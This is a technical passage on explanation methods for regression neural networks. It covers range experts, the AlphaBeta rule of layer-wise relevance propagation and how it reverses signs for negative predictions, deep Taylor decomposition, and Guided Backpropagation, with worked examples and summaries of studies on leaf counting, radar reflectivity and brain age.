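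They also stretched one carbon–oxygen bond by 0.4 ångström, which makes a molecule less stable. The retrained network's explanation changed visibly at that bond, while the original network's hardly changed. But the original network predicted an energy change of 1.45 eV and the retrained one 2.46 eV, even though their average errors on ordinary molecules were almost the same, at 0.017 and 0.015 eV. The clearer heatmap therefore explains the retrained network's prediction, and may not explain the original network's.

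### Splitting the output into ranges

*XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024) extends the idea so that the network can be prepared once and used with many reference values. It divides the output into consecutive ranges of width τ and adds a "range expert" for each. With τ = 500, a prediction of 1,100 becomes 500 + 500 + 100. To explain why the prediction is above 1,000, the user explains only the last 100. The user can also give each range a weight. For explanation methods that are linear in the output, the resulting scores are the weighted sum of the scores for each range.

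Clipping the output this way is not enough for LRP, just as changing the bias was not, because all the ranges would still depend on a single output neuron and share one explanation below it. So the researchers train a small replacement for the top of the network, which computes each range separately from the hidden activations. During training they randomly switch off some of those activations, so that the replacement learns to respond to missing features as the original does.

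The researchers applied this to people whose predicted age was above 77. Ordinary LRP gave mostly positive scores across the face, but explaining only the range above 77 gave the mouth a negative score. To check this, they covered parts of each face with the same part of an average, and therefore younger, face. Covering the eyes consistently lowered the predicted age, but covering the mouth raised it for many people. The range-specific explanation therefore had the correct sign for the mouth, which larger effects had hidden in the ordinary explanation.

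A turbine that does not quite face the wind loses power. In one test, the researchers added known losses of this kind to real operating data from a 2-megawatt turbine, then compared the loss that LRP assigned to the misalignment with the true loss, in physical units. Ordinary LRP systematically overestimated the loss, while the range experts came much closer on average. Such an error matters to an operator deciding whether a repair is worth the cost, and a ranking of features would not have revealed it.

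The researchers also measured faithfulness by replacing inputs, in order of their scores, with values from real examples near the reference and recording how quickly the prediction changed. On five datasets, range experts improved LRP's result by 2.5 percent (Californian house prices) to 50.7 percent (images of handwritten digits placed on a continuous scale). Integrated Gradients improved by only 1.9 to 10.6 percent, but it started from a better position because it already used the average input as its reference. On the digit images, using three ranges raised LRP from 0.40 to 0.56 on this measure, where higher is better, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.93 without any range experts. Integrated Gradients may therefore be the simpler choice when the network is small enough for the extra gradient calculations and a sensible reference input exists.

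## How the AlphaBeta rule changes the scores

The AlphaBeta rule separates the contributions that raise a neuron's sum from those that lower it, and shares out relevance within each group. Bach and colleagues proposed it to stabilise LRP without absorbing relevance the way LRP-epsilon does. Contributions of the same sign cannot cancel, so dividing each one by its group's total instead of the net sum keeps every fraction between 0 and 1. In a regression network, however, the rule can give scores the wrong sign when the prediction is negative, so that inputs that raised the prediction get negative scores and inputs that lowered it get positive ones.

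### The formula and its two common settings

Let $z_{jk}^+$ be the contribution of neuron j to neuron k if it is positive, and zero otherwise. Let $z_{jk}^-$ be the contribution if it is negative, and zero otherwise. The rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \left( \alpha \, \frac{z_{jk}^+}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^+} - \beta \, \frac{z_{jk}^-}{\sum_{j'} z_{j'k}^-} \right) R_k, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1, \quad \beta \ge 0$$

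Neither fraction is negative, because the second one divides a negative number by a negative total. The positive contributions to neuron k therefore share $\alpha R_k$ and the negative ones share $-\beta R_k$. These amounts add up to $(\alpha - \beta) R_k$, which equals $R_k$ because of the constraint.

Bach and colleagues write the AlphaBeta rule with a plus sign and the constraint α + β = 1, so the variant now called alpha2beta1 appears in their paper as α = 2 and β = −1. Putting those values into the formula above would triple the total relevance at every layer.

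Alpha1beta0 gives all of $R_k$ to the positive contributions and nothing to the negative ones. Alpha2beta1 gives $2R_k$ to the positive contributions and $-R_k$ to the negative ones, whatever their sizes. If the hidden activations in the example network were 4 and 0.02, their contributions to the output would be 12 and −0.08, and the prediction would be 11.92. LRP-0 returns those contributions as the two neurons' relevance. Alpha2beta1 returns 23.84 and −11.92, so a negligible effect looks half as important as the main one.

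Bach and colleagues used this fixed ratio to explain why their alpha2beta1 heatmaps of photographs were mostly positive. They considered the ratio reasonable for ReLU neurons, which are active only when the positive contributions outweigh the negative ones. This argument does not apply to the output neuron of a typical regression network, which has no ReLU.

### Positive contributions or positive weights

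Some versions of alpha1beta0 select positive weights instead of positive contributions. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) calls this the z⁺ rule and treats it as equivalent to alpha1beta0. The two give the same scores wherever all the activations are zero or positive, as they are after a ReLU. They can differ in the first layer of a network with standardised inputs, because a negative input times a negative weight makes a positive contribution.

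Selecting positive contributions and selecting positive weights can assign all the relevance to different inputs. With x1 = −1 and x2 = −2, the first hidden neuron receives −3 from x1 and 4 from x2, so h1 = 1. The second receives 1 − 8 = −7 and outputs 0, and the prediction is 3. LRP-0 gives −9 to x1 and 12 to x2. Selecting positive contributions gives the whole 3 to x2, which raised the prediction. Selecting positive weights gives the whole 3 to x1, because only x1 has a positive weight to the first hidden neuron, even though x1 lowered the prediction.

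Anyone using alpha1beta0 on standardised data should therefore check which version their software implements. The calculations below keep only positive contributions, as in the formula.

### The example network under both settings

At input A = (2, 1), the prediction is 4. Hidden neuron h1 contributes 12 to it and h2 contributes −8. Alpha1beta0 gives the whole 4 to h1 and nothing to h2. In the layer below, x1 makes the only positive contribution to h1, so x1 receives the whole 4 and x2 receives nothing.

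Alpha2beta1 assigns a relevance of 2 × 4 = 8 to h1 and −4 to h2. From h1, x1 receives 16 and x2 receives −8. At h2, x2 contributes positively and x1 negatively, so the relevance of −4 becomes −8 for x2 and 4 for x1. Adding these gives scores of 20 for x1 and −16 for x2.

The same steps at B = (1, 1) and C = (1, 2) give the scores below, with x1 first in each pair.

| Input | Prediction | LRP-0 | Alpha1beta0 | Alpha2beta1 |
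|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 26, −22 | 4, 0 | 20, −16 |
| B | −9 | 13, −22 | −9, 0 | −45, 36 |
| C | −28 | 4, −32 | undefined (0/0) | −28, 56 |

At A, the alpha2beta1 scores are similar to those from LRP-0 but slightly smaller in magnitude. At B, both alpha2beta1 scores have the wrong sign. According to LRP-0, x1 raised the prediction by 13 and x2 lowered it by 22, but alpha2beta1 attributes the low prediction to x1. Alpha1beta0 does too, and gives x2 a score of zero. Both sets of scores still add up to −9, so checking conservation would not reveal the error.

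The resemblance at A is partly a coincidence. At both A and B, alpha2beta1 gives x1 five times the prediction and x2 minus four times the prediction. Each neuron in this network has exactly one positive and one negative contribution at these points, so every fraction in the formula is 1 and the sizes of the contributions don't affect the result. In a wider network, the fractions vary within the positive and negative groups, but each group's total relevance still depends only on the relevance of the neuron above.

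### Why a negative prediction reverses the signs

The reversal happens at the output neuron. LRP-0 gives hidden neuron j the relevance $(z_j / y) \times y$, where y is the prediction. Here y cancels, leaving the contribution $z_j$ with its own sign. The AlphaBeta rule divides each contribution by the total of the contributions with the same sign, so the sign of y does not cancel. If y is negative, every neuron that raised the prediction gets negative relevance, and with alpha2beta1 every neuron that lowered it gets positive relevance.

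This reversal does not happen at hidden ReLU neurons, because an active one always has a positive sum. If its relevance is negative because it lowers the prediction, the inputs that activate it should have negative relevance too. Hidden neurons with a hyperbolic tangent activation can have negative sums, so they can cause the same reversal as the output.

Alpha1beta0 also restricts the whole map to one sign. It calculates each neuron's relevance as a weighted sum of the relevances above it, and the weights are never negative. If the output neuron starts with a negative value, every value below it is therefore negative or zero. Sixt and Landgraf write that the z⁺ rule always returns positive relevance, which is true in their setting because they define the network's output as non-negative. For a regression network, it is true only when the starting relevance is positive.

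An input may also have lowered the prediction even when the map has only positive scores. At A, alpha1beta0 gives x2 a score of zero, but without x2 the network would predict 18 instead of 4.

The choice of unit can change the sign of a score. The earlier conversion from Celsius to kelvin adds a bias of 273.15, so the prediction at B becomes 264.15. If the bias counts as an extra neuron, alpha1beta0 divides the prediction between h1 and the bias in proportion to their contributions, 3 and 273.15. The score of x1 is then 264.15 × 3 / 276.15, or about 2.9, whereas in Celsius it was −9. At A, the score of x1 rises from 4 to about 11.7. The LRP-0 scores are the same in both units.

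Higgs and colleagues found a milder distortion in their Lorenz-63 forecasts when they used alpha1beta0 in only the penultimate layer and LRP-epsilon in the others. The scores gave more weight to the lower parts of the system's two lobes and less to the upper parts. They attribute this to the rule favouring positive changes in the forecast. The signed correlation with Gradient × Input fell from 0.95 under LRP-epsilon to 0.68.

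### When the total is no longer conserved

The constraint α − β = 1 guarantees conservation only if a neuron has contributions of both signs. At C, h1 is off and h2 contributes −28, so the output receives no positive contributions. Alpha1beta0 then divides zero by zero. Depending on how the software handles this, the result may be an error, invalid numbers or a map of zeros.

The alpha2beta1 scores for C in the table are for software that replaces 0/0 with zero. The positive share is then zero, so h2 receives −1 × (−28) = 28. The layer below conserves this amount, so the inputs' scores add up to +28, although the prediction is −28.

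The total relevance can also grow. At (2, 0), the prediction is 18, only h1 is active, and its only contribution comes from x1. With no negative contributions to offset the extra positive relevance, alpha2beta1 doubles the relevance in each layer, and x1 ends up with 72. One solution is to use LRP-0 at any neuron whose contributions all have the same sign, which gives x1 the correct 18.

Wide layers rarely have neurons with contributions of only one sign, but a regression network's last hidden layer may be narrow or have few active neurons. Comparing the sum of the scores with the prediction is a quick way to detect the problem.

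Biases remove relevance as well. Bach and colleagues add a positive bias to the positive total and a negative bias to the negative total. In today's notation, the amount that neuron k passes on to the layer below is

$$R_k \left( 1 - \alpha \frac{b_k^+}{z_k^+} + \beta \frac{b_k^-}{z_k^-} \right)$$

where $z_k^+$ and $z_k^-$ are the two totals including the bias. A negative bias therefore increases the amount that reaches the inputs if β is above zero, and under alpha1beta0 it has no effect on this amount. The rule avoids the leak caused by ε, but not the one caused by biases.

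### Two ways to correct the signs

The simplest remedy is to use LRP-0 for the output layer and the AlphaBeta rule only below it. The hidden neurons h1 and h2 then receive their actual contributions to the output, which are 12 and −8 at A. Alpha1beta0 passes the 12 to x1 and the −8 to x2, because x1 makes the only positive contribution to h1 and x2 makes the only positive contribution to h2.

| Input | LRP-0 throughout | LRP-0, then alpha1beta0 | LRP-0, then alpha2beta1 |
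|---|---|---|---|
| A | 26, −22 | 12, −8 | 32, −28 |
| B | 13, −22 | 3, −12 | 18, −27 |
| C | 4, −32 | 0, −28 | 28, −56 |

All the non-zero scores now have the same sign as under LRP-0, and each pair adds up to the prediction. The program can also assign the contributions to the hidden neurons directly, without dividing by the prediction and then multiplying by it, so it works even when the prediction is zero. For example, at (2.2, 1.3), the hidden neurons contribute 12 and −12, and alpha1beta0 in the lower layer gives 12 to x1 and −12 to x2.

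The sizes of the scores are still unreliable. At A, alpha1beta0 leaves out the 8 that x1 adds to the output by lowering h2 and the 6 that x2 subtracts from it by lowering h1. At C, alpha2beta1 gives x1 a score of 28, seven times its LRP-0 score.

The remedy does not guarantee correct signs in every network either. If the output weight of h2 were 1 instead of −4, the prediction at A would be 14, and LRP-0 would give 16 to x1 and −2 to x2. With alpha1beta0 in the lower layer, the scores would be 12 and 2. The score for x2 would be positive because alpha1beta0 counts only the increase x2 causes through h2, not the larger decrease it causes through h1.

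Published studies already use this mixture of rules. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* applies LRP-epsilon to the fully connected top layer of tissue-image classifiers and the AlphaBeta rule to the convolutional layers below. The resulting heatmaps show evidence both for and against a class. Higgs and colleagues cite a regression example from 2025, in which Hoffman and colleagues explained forecasts of the daily velocity of Arctic sea ice. They used alpha1beta0 in the convolutional layers and LRP-epsilon elsewhere, and the maps highlighted known physical drivers such as wind.

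The other remedy is to explain −f when the prediction f is negative. At B, the rule then divides up 9 instead of −9. Reversing the signs of the output weights changes the contributions to −3 from h1 and 12 from h2, so alpha1beta0 gives the whole 9 to h2 and then to x2. The scores are 0 and 9, meaning that x2 lowered the original prediction by 9. At C, the scores are 0 and 28, and there is no longer a division by zero.

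The weights must be reversed as well as the starting relevance, because starting from 9 with the original weights would assign a relevance of 9 to x1, the input that raised the prediction.

Explaining −f still produces a one-sided map. At B, it shows what lowered the prediction and omits x1, just as the map for f at A shows what raised the prediction and omits x2. Each average over a dataset should therefore include only one kind of map. Otherwise, a feature's average would mix its role in raising positive predictions with its role in lowering negative ones.

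### The justification by deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition gives alpha1beta0 a theoretical justification. Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019) present it in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* as a foundation for LRP as a whole. A Taylor expansion describes a function near a chosen point by using its value and slopes there. Deep Taylor decomposition applies this to each neuron separately, using as its reference a root point where the neuron's output would be zero.

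For an active ReLU neuron with weights $w_j$, incoming values $a_j$ and root point $\tilde{a}$, the output is exactly

$$\sum_j w_j (a_j - \tilde{a}_j)$$

Each term is the share of one incoming value. The first hidden neuron at input A has an activation of 4, and its possible root points all lie on the line 3x1 = 2x2. Four of them are:

| Root point | What changes between A and the root point | Share of x1 | Share of x2 | Corresponding rule |
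|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Both inputs shrink to zero | 6 | −2 | LRP-0 |
| (0.67, 1) | Only x1, the positive contributor, shrinks | 4 | 0 | Alpha1beta0 |
| (1.08, 1.62) | The inputs move to the nearest point on the line | 2.77 | 1.23 | Squared weights |
| (2, 3) | Only x2 changes | 0 | 4 | None of these three |

All four pairs of shares add up to 4. In general, if the root point lies in direction v from the actual values, input j receives the fraction $w_j v_j / \sum_{j'} w_{j'} v_{j'}$ of the neuron's relevance. Setting v equal to the incoming values gives LRP-0, keeping only the incoming values with positive weights gives the z⁺ rule, and setting v equal to the weights gives the rule based on squared weights.

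In the theory, the z⁺ rule is the better choice for layers that follow a ReLU because their inputs are never negative, and the root point should consist of inputs that could occur there. Shrinking only the inputs with positive weights always leads to such a point if the neuron is active and its bias is not positive. The rule based on squared weights can lead to a root point with negative values, so it is the better choice for inputs that may have either sign.

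At A, alpha1beta0 compares h1 with its value at (0.67, 1) and h2 with its value at (2, 0.5). Because these points differ, the user has no single reference input to inspect, unlike with Integrated Gradients.

To propagate relevance from layer to layer, the theory assumes that each neuron's relevance is its activation times a constant, positive factor. At A, alpha1beta0 gives h1 a relevance of 4, and its activation is 4, so the factor is 1. At B, h1 has a relevance of −9 and an activation of 1, so the factor is −9. This violates the assumption, so the theory does not justify using alpha1beta0 at the output when the prediction is negative.

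The root point explains where the −9 comes from. With h2 fixed at 3, h1 would have to rise from 1 to 4 for the prediction to reach zero. The score is 3 × (1 − 4) = −9, meaning that h1 was too small to cancel the effect of h2. This is true, but most readers of a heatmap would take the negative score to mean that h1 lowered the prediction. At C, h1 is zero and scaling cannot change it, so there is no root point in the required direction and the rule gives 0/0.

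### The objection that root points can justify almost anything

Sixt and Landgraf argue that the theory places too few limits on the choice of root point. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and the gradient is constant within each one. The expansion is exact only if the root point and the input lie in the same region. They prove that working layer by layer does not enlarge the permitted region, even though this approach was chosen partly to avoid the difficulties of expanding the whole network at once.

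If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the procedure reduces to the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and its root point. With a root point of zero, this is Gradient × Input. If the root points move with the input, as they do under alpha1beta0, the relevance formula gains a term that depends on how they move. The theory does not restrict this movement, so a suitable choice of root points could produce any explanation.

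They also tested whether the usual rules meet the theory's condition that a root point lie in the same linear region as the input. They calculated the root points for 1,000 inputs to a small network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights. For each of four rules, some root points had a different gradient from the input and so lay outside its linear region. With LRP-gamma at γ = 1, only 38.7 percent had the same gradient. In 13.9 percent of cases, the network's output was the same at the root point as at the input, so there was no difference in output to explain. These results show that the condition can fail, but because the network was untrained, they do not show how often it fails in practice.

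Bach and colleagues described LRP as a set of constraints that an explanation must satisfy, rather than one particular solution. Montavon, Binder and colleagues discuss separately how to choose rules for each layer to get a good explanation. On this view, root points help to interpret the rules, but the evidence for a rule has to come from tests.

This reply defends LRP as a practical method but no longer claims that the theory proves a particular rule right. The four root points in the table support Sixt and Landgraf's argument even for a single neuron. The last root point assigns all the relevance to x2, although x2 lowered the neuron's activation, and the theory does not exclude this root point.

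The objection does not affect the arithmetic of LRP-0, which Gradient × Input confirms independently. Root points are also still useful for describing what a rule compares. In practice, a regression user has to decide whether it makes sense to compare each neuron with a state in which everything that opposed it stays the same. Sixt and Landgraf also link the freedom in choosing root points to a practical fault of alpha1beta0, whose maps hardly depend on the network's upper layers.

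### When a one-sided map is reasonable

A one-sided map can be enough when the output is never negative, an output of zero leaves little to explain, and the user only wants to know what pushed the value up. *Development and Interpretation of a Neural Network-Based Synthetic Radar Reflectivity Estimator* (Hilburn, Ebert-Uphoff and Miller, 2020) describes such a case. Its network uses satellite images to estimate radar reflectivity, which measures how strongly rain and hail return a radar signal. The estimates could cover areas where mountains block the radar or where there is no radar, such as over the ocean. The target ranged from 0 to 60 dBZ, the logarithmic unit of reflectivity, and the strongest storms mattered most.

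The network's inputs were three infrared channels and a lightning map, all scaled to between 0 and 1. Because no input was negative, selecting positive contributions would give the same result as selecting positive weights, even in the first layer. The researchers also inverted the infrared temperatures so that the cold tops of storm clouds had values near 1. Without this step, the coldest clouds would have had values near 0 and could have received almost no relevance.

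Hilburn and colleagues used alpha1beta0 throughout to find the locations where higher values tended to raise the estimate. When there was lightning near the chosen pixel, the relevance in all four channels concentrated where the lightning was. After they set the lightning channel to zero and repeated the analysis, the relevance moved to places where the infrared temperature changed sharply, such as the edges of storm clouds.

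Experiments without LRP also supported the conclusion that the network relies on sharp edges. When the researchers restricted the network to one pixel at a time and one infrared channel, it produced no echoes above 35 dBZ in a representative storm scene. When it could also use neighbouring pixels, it detected 24 percent of the areas above that level. It also gave higher estimates for artificial storm images with sharper edges.

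Higgs and colleagues consider alpha1beta0 a natural choice for this task because the output is bounded and non-negative and they are interested in extreme values. They suggest that rules which favour positive contributions may also suit the study of heatwaves or heavy rain. The same rule would be a poor choice for temperature anomalies or a company's profit, where negative values are common and matter as much as positive ones.

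Hilburn and colleagues advise readers to look for overall trends in their maps rather than interpret individual pixels. The maps also could not show what kept an estimate low. For example, if dry air next to a storm reduced the predicted reflectivity, alpha1beta0 would leave that effect out. A warm, cloud-free pixel had an inverted value near zero, so it could receive little relevance even under a signed rule.

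## What Guided Backpropagation shows instead

Guided Backpropagation is a separate method from LRP. It computes a modified derivative of the output with respect to each input, so it measures a kind of sensitivity rather than dividing the prediction among the inputs. The two often appear together because both run backward through the network and produce heatmaps. The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (2026) puts both under "modified backpropagation", but distinguishes methods that change the gradient at the ReLU from LRP, which conserves relevance. In a regression network, Guided Backpropagation discards much of the information about why a prediction is low.

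### The rule at a ReLU

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced the method to visualise what single neurons in an image classifier respond to. The backward pass starts with a signal of 1 on the chosen neuron. Each neuron below receives the sum of the signals above it, multiplied by the connecting weights, just as in an ordinary derivative. The only change is at the ReLUs. Let $z_k$ be the sum that neuron k received on the forward pass and $s_k$ the signal that reaches it from above. Three methods let the following through:

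- plain gradient: $s_k$ if $z_k > 0$, otherwise 0
- deconvolution: $s_k$ if $s_k > 0$, otherwise 0
- Guided Backpropagation: $s_k$ if both $z_k > 0$ and $s_k > 0$, otherwise 0

Deconvolution, an earlier method by Zeiler and Fergus, passes a positive signal back even through a neuron that was inactive. It depends on the image only through max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small region, because the program stores the positions of those values. The network that Springenberg and colleagues wanted to examine had no max-pooling layers, and deconvolution gave no recognisable pictures of its higher layers. Guided Backpropagation gave sharp pictures because its result depends on which ReLUs were active for the image.

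Guided Backpropagation blocks the negative signals because they belong to neurons that decrease the activation under study. This is sensible for seeing the pattern that excites a neuron, but the neurons that lower the predicted price matter as much as the others when explaining why a house is cheap.

### The example network

At input A = (2, 1), the signal of 1 at the output is multiplied by the two output weights, giving 3 at h1 and −4 at h2. Both neurons are on, but the −4 is set to zero because it is negative. The 3 is then multiplied by h1's input weights, 3 and −2, giving 9 for x1 and −6 for x2. The calculation for B is the same. At C, h1 is off and h2 has a negative signal, so nothing reaches the inputs.

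| Input | Prediction | Plain gradient | Deconvolution | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (2, 1) | 4 | 13, −22 | 9, −6 | 9, −6 |
| B = (1, 1) | −9 | 13, −22 | 9, −6 | 9, −6 |
| C = (1, 2) | −28 | 4, −16 | 9, −6 | 0, 0 |

C has the lowest prediction of the three, and its map is blank. At A and B, Guided Backpropagation ranks x1 above x2, although the output is more sensitive to x2. Deconvolution gives the same scores for every input because this network has no max-pooling.

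### Why the reasons for a low prediction disappear

In a network with one linear output, the backpropagated signal at each neuron in the last hidden layer is that neuron's output weight. Guided Backpropagation sets negative signals to zero, so for every input it removes the neurons with negative output weights, which lower the prediction whenever they are active. For example, if a network predicts a battery's remaining life as a constant minus several kinds of wear, all its output weights are negative and every battery gets a blank map.

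This is less of a problem for a classifier because it has an output for each class. Evidence against "cat" may appear as evidence for "dog" in the map for the "dog" output. A regression network with one output has no second map that could show the missing evidence.

Further down, the method clips the sum of the signals at a neuron, not each path's signal separately. A neuron that receives 5 by one path and −3 by another passes on 2, while one that receives 3 and −5 passes on nothing. No ReLU sits below the first layer of weights, so the last step can still produce negative scores, like the −6 for x2. Some versions remove these negative scores too. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) uses a variant in which a pixel stands out only if it has a path to the output with all neurons active and all derivatives positive, down to the pixel itself. In the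 example network, this would leave 9 for x1 and 0 for x2.

The remaining scores can also have the wrong sign. If the weight from x1 to h2 were 4 instead of −1, the derivative of the output with respect to x1 at A would be 9 − 16 = −7. Guided Backpropagation would still give 9, so increasing x1 would appear to raise the prediction when it actually lowers it.

As with alpha1beta0, explaining −y recovers some of what is missing. The signals at h1 and h2 are then −3 and 4, and the scores are −4 and 16 at all three inputs. Reversing the signs of the scores gives 4 and −16 for y. At A and B, adding these to the original 9 and −6 gives 13 and −22, which is the plain gradient. This sum is exact only for networks with one hidden layer, because in deeper ones the two passes clip different signals as they move back through the layers.

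The starting signal should also be checked, because some programs begin the backward pass with the neuron's value instead of 1. If the value is positive, this only rescales the map. At B the pass would start from −9, the signal at h2 would become 36, and the scores would be −36 and 144. That is the map for −y multiplied by 9, and a reader couldn't tell from the picture that it was for −y instead of y.

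### How it differs from alpha1beta0

Alpha1beta0 and Guided Backpropagation both discard negative information, and their heatmaps of photographs can look much alike, but their calculations differ in almost every other way.

| | Guided Backpropagation | Alpha1beta0 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity passed back | A modified derivative, starting from 1 | Shares of the prediction |
| What it discards | Negative total signals at ReLUs | Every negative contribution |
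| Role of activations | Only whether a neuron is on | Their sizes set the shares |
| Normalisation | None | Divides by the total of the positive contributions |
| Conservation | No | Yes, apart from biases and neurons without positive contributions |
| Unit of the scores | Output unit per input unit | Output unit |
| Negative input scores | Possible, through the first layer's weights | Only if the starting relevance is negative |
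| Scores at A | 9, −6 | 4, 0 |
| Scores at B | 9, −6 | −9, 0 |
| Scores at C | 0, 0 | Undefined (0/0) |

Doubling input A to (4, 2) doubles the prediction to 8. The alpha1beta0 scores also double, to 8 and 0, while Guided Backpropagation still gives 9 and −6 because the same neurons are on. Higgs and colleagues distinguish local sensitivities from LRP in general in the same way. They consider LRP better suited to checking which variables a model relies on than to diagnosing how unstable the underlying system is.

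The difference in units matters most for tabular data. If x1 is a length and someone converts it from metres to centimetres, adjusting the weights to match, its Guided Backpropagation score falls from 9 to 0.09, while its LRP scores do not change. A Guided Backpropagation ranking of floor area against building age therefore depends on the units or standardisation of each input. Pixels all share one unit, so this problem hardly arises with photographs.

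Guided Backpropagation is more stable than alpha1beta0 when the output is converted from Celsius to kelvin. The conversion only adds a bias, which does not affect the derivatives, so the scores stay at 9 and −6. Under alpha1beta0, the same conversion changed the sign of x1's score at B.

Some researchers multiply the Guided Backpropagation scores by the inputs, which gives products in the unit of the output. At A the products are 18 and −6, the same values that LRP-0 assigns to the inputs through h1. They sum to 12 rather than the prediction of 4 because the −8 from h2 is missing. At B they sum to 3, although the prediction is −9.

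### Counting leaves with both methods

*Understanding Deep Neural Networks For Regression In Leaf Counting* (Dobrescu, Giuffrida and Tsaftaris, 2019) applied Guided Backpropagation and alpha2beta1 to the same regression network. The network was VGG-16, a standard image classifier, with its top replaced by layers that output one number. It was trained to count leaves in overhead photographs of *Arabidopsis* and tobacco plants from the four datasets of a 2017 leaf-counting challenge. Its mean squared error was 1.20, and 41 percent of its counts were exactly right. An earlier network with a different architecture had reached 1.11 and 44 percent.

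The researchers used Guided Backpropagation to find the relevant parts of the image, and LRP to see which parts raised the count and which lowered it. Both methods highlighted the edges of the leaf blades and mostly ignored the soil. To test this, the researchers edited a photograph of a plant with nine leaves:

- With soil texture in place of the centres of several leaves, the network still counted nine.
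- Without the stalks of several larger leaves, it also counted nine.
- With an extra leaf that did not touch the plant, it counted ten.

In another photograph, a black box over the background left the count at 13, and a box over one leaf reduced it to 12.

These edits support the claim that the network does not need the leaf centres or the stalks. The evidence that it uses the edges is less direct, because no edit removed the edges and kept the centres. Hiding a whole leaf removes both, and putting soil in the middle of a leaf keeps the outer edge and may add a new one. The published counts are also whole numbers, so a shift of a few tenths of a leaf would not appear. A test over many images, with the network's unrounded outputs, would have been much stronger.

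In all the images, the LRP maps of the last convolutional layer had a conspicuous top row that did not correspond to the plant. In a more systematic test, the researchers ran the network on all four datasets, first with this row set to zero and then with only this row kept.

| Last convolutional layer | Mean squared error | Exact counts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.20 | 41% |
| Top row set to zero | 1.19 | 41% |
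| Only the top row kept | 126.16 | 0% |

Dobrescu and colleagues conclude that the network stores information there that it does not need for counting. The result also shows that a region can stand out in an alpha2beta1 heatmap and have almost no effect on the network's accuracy. The row's positive and negative effects may cancel, which the fixed shares of alpha2beta1 would hide.

The one practical benefit of the LRP analysis was showing that about 40 percent of the neurons in the fully connected layers were mostly inactive, whatever the image. The researchers halved the size of those layers and retrained the network, which cut its parameters by more than a third. The error rose from 1.20 to 1.33, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the share of exact counts stayed at 41 percent.

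Leaf counts are never negative, so the sign reversal that the AlphaBeta rule produces for negative predictions could not appear in the study. The study also did not test whether the size of any score was right, for example whether the relevance of one leaf came to about one. Its results therefore give no reason to trust either method on temperature anomalies or profits, which can be negative.

### Why the maps resemble the input

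Guided Backpropagation tends to show edges anyway, which makes the agreement on edges weaker evidence. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the method approximately returns the input image for a simple convolutional network with random weights (one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a linear output layer). That network is untrained, so the picture cannot reflect any reasoning.

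Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, illustrate the reason with eight hidden neurons and a two-dimensional input. Suppose the neurons' weight vectors have length 1 and point in eight evenly spaced directions, starting from (1, 0). For the input (2, 1), the four neurons whose weight vectors point within 90 degrees of the input are on. These four vectors add up to about (2.4, 1.0), which points in almost the same direction as the input.

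Guided Backpropagation adds up the weight vectors of the active neurons whose backpropagated signal is positive. If the output weights are random, these are a random half of the active neurons, and in a wide layer their weight vectors still average out to the direction of the input. The plain gradient also includes the other half with negative signs, so the two halves largely cancel and its map looks like noise.

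The number of neurons needed for a good copy grows with the number of values each neuron receives. Nie and colleagues estimate that a few thousand filters, each covering 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, are enough to bring the error below 0.1. In a fully connected layer, each neuron receives the whole image, and even 70,000 neurons gave a worse copy of a small image than 64 convolutional filters. A tabular regression network with ten inputs resembles the convolutional case because each neuron receives only ten values. By the same estimate, about a thousand hidden neurons with random weights would return something close to the row of data.

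The argument holds whichever half of the neurons has positive signals, so in a wide random network the maps for y and −y look the same. A map of what raises the predicted age would then be nearly identical to a map of what lowers it. The example network behaves differently because it has only two hidden neurons, with weights that are far from random.

For trained networks, Nie and colleagues offer an explanation and experiments but no proof. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, above all edges, so image patches without those patterns drop out and the map copies only part of the image. In a trained VGG-16, they compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes over 10,000 images. The plain gradient maps differed far more between classes than the Guided Backpropagation maps did. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network called it a busby, a tall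 fur hat. The gradient map changed visibly, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly did. Adebayo and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation maps also look similar after the weights are replaced with random ones, a result that Sarpong and Commey count among the strongest criticisms of the method.

Zheng and colleagues extend the theory to random weight vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction, even if they don't follow a normal distribution. They also extend it to alpha1beta0, which they rewrite as a gradient with the negative weights removed, multiplied by a normalising factor and then by the input. Before the multiplication by the input, alpha1beta0's maps align with the image in the same way.

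They then leave out the normalising factor, because software rescales heatmaps before displaying them. This is harmless for a picture, but in regression that factor makes the scores add up to the prediction in euros or degrees. They therefore establish that the maps look similar, not that the scores are similar in size.

They view the maps more favourably than Nie and colleagues do. They argue that a Guided Backpropagation map shows which information from the input the network uses, although it does not score each pixel's importance. In one experiment, they fed the maps into an image classifier in place of the photographs. When the classifier's response stayed similar, its original decision was more often correct. When they deleted most of the connections in the upper layers, the maps lost much of their content, so the maps depend on the weights to some extent. Such a map may help a regression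 user see which parts of the input the network uses, but it cannot show how much, or in which direction, each part moved the prediction.

### Recent uses on regression networks

Researchers still use Guided Backpropagation on regression networks. In *Rate of brain aging associates with future executive function*, Cheng, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied it to a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. After they adapted the network to older adults and children in Singapore, its average error was about 3.3 years for the adults and 0.6 years for the children. They then averaged the maps within each group and kept the 10 percent of points with the highest values.

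In the older adults, regions near the lateral ventricles, the large fluid-filled spaces in the brain, made up 7 of the 15 highest-ranking features. White matter was more prominent in the children. Cheng and colleagues caution that the method tended to highlight boundaries between tissues, so neighbouring structures such as the fornix probably ranked highly in part because of the size of the ventricles. This is the same difficulty as with the leaf edges, since the ventricles enlarge with age but also have some of the clearest edges in a brain scan.

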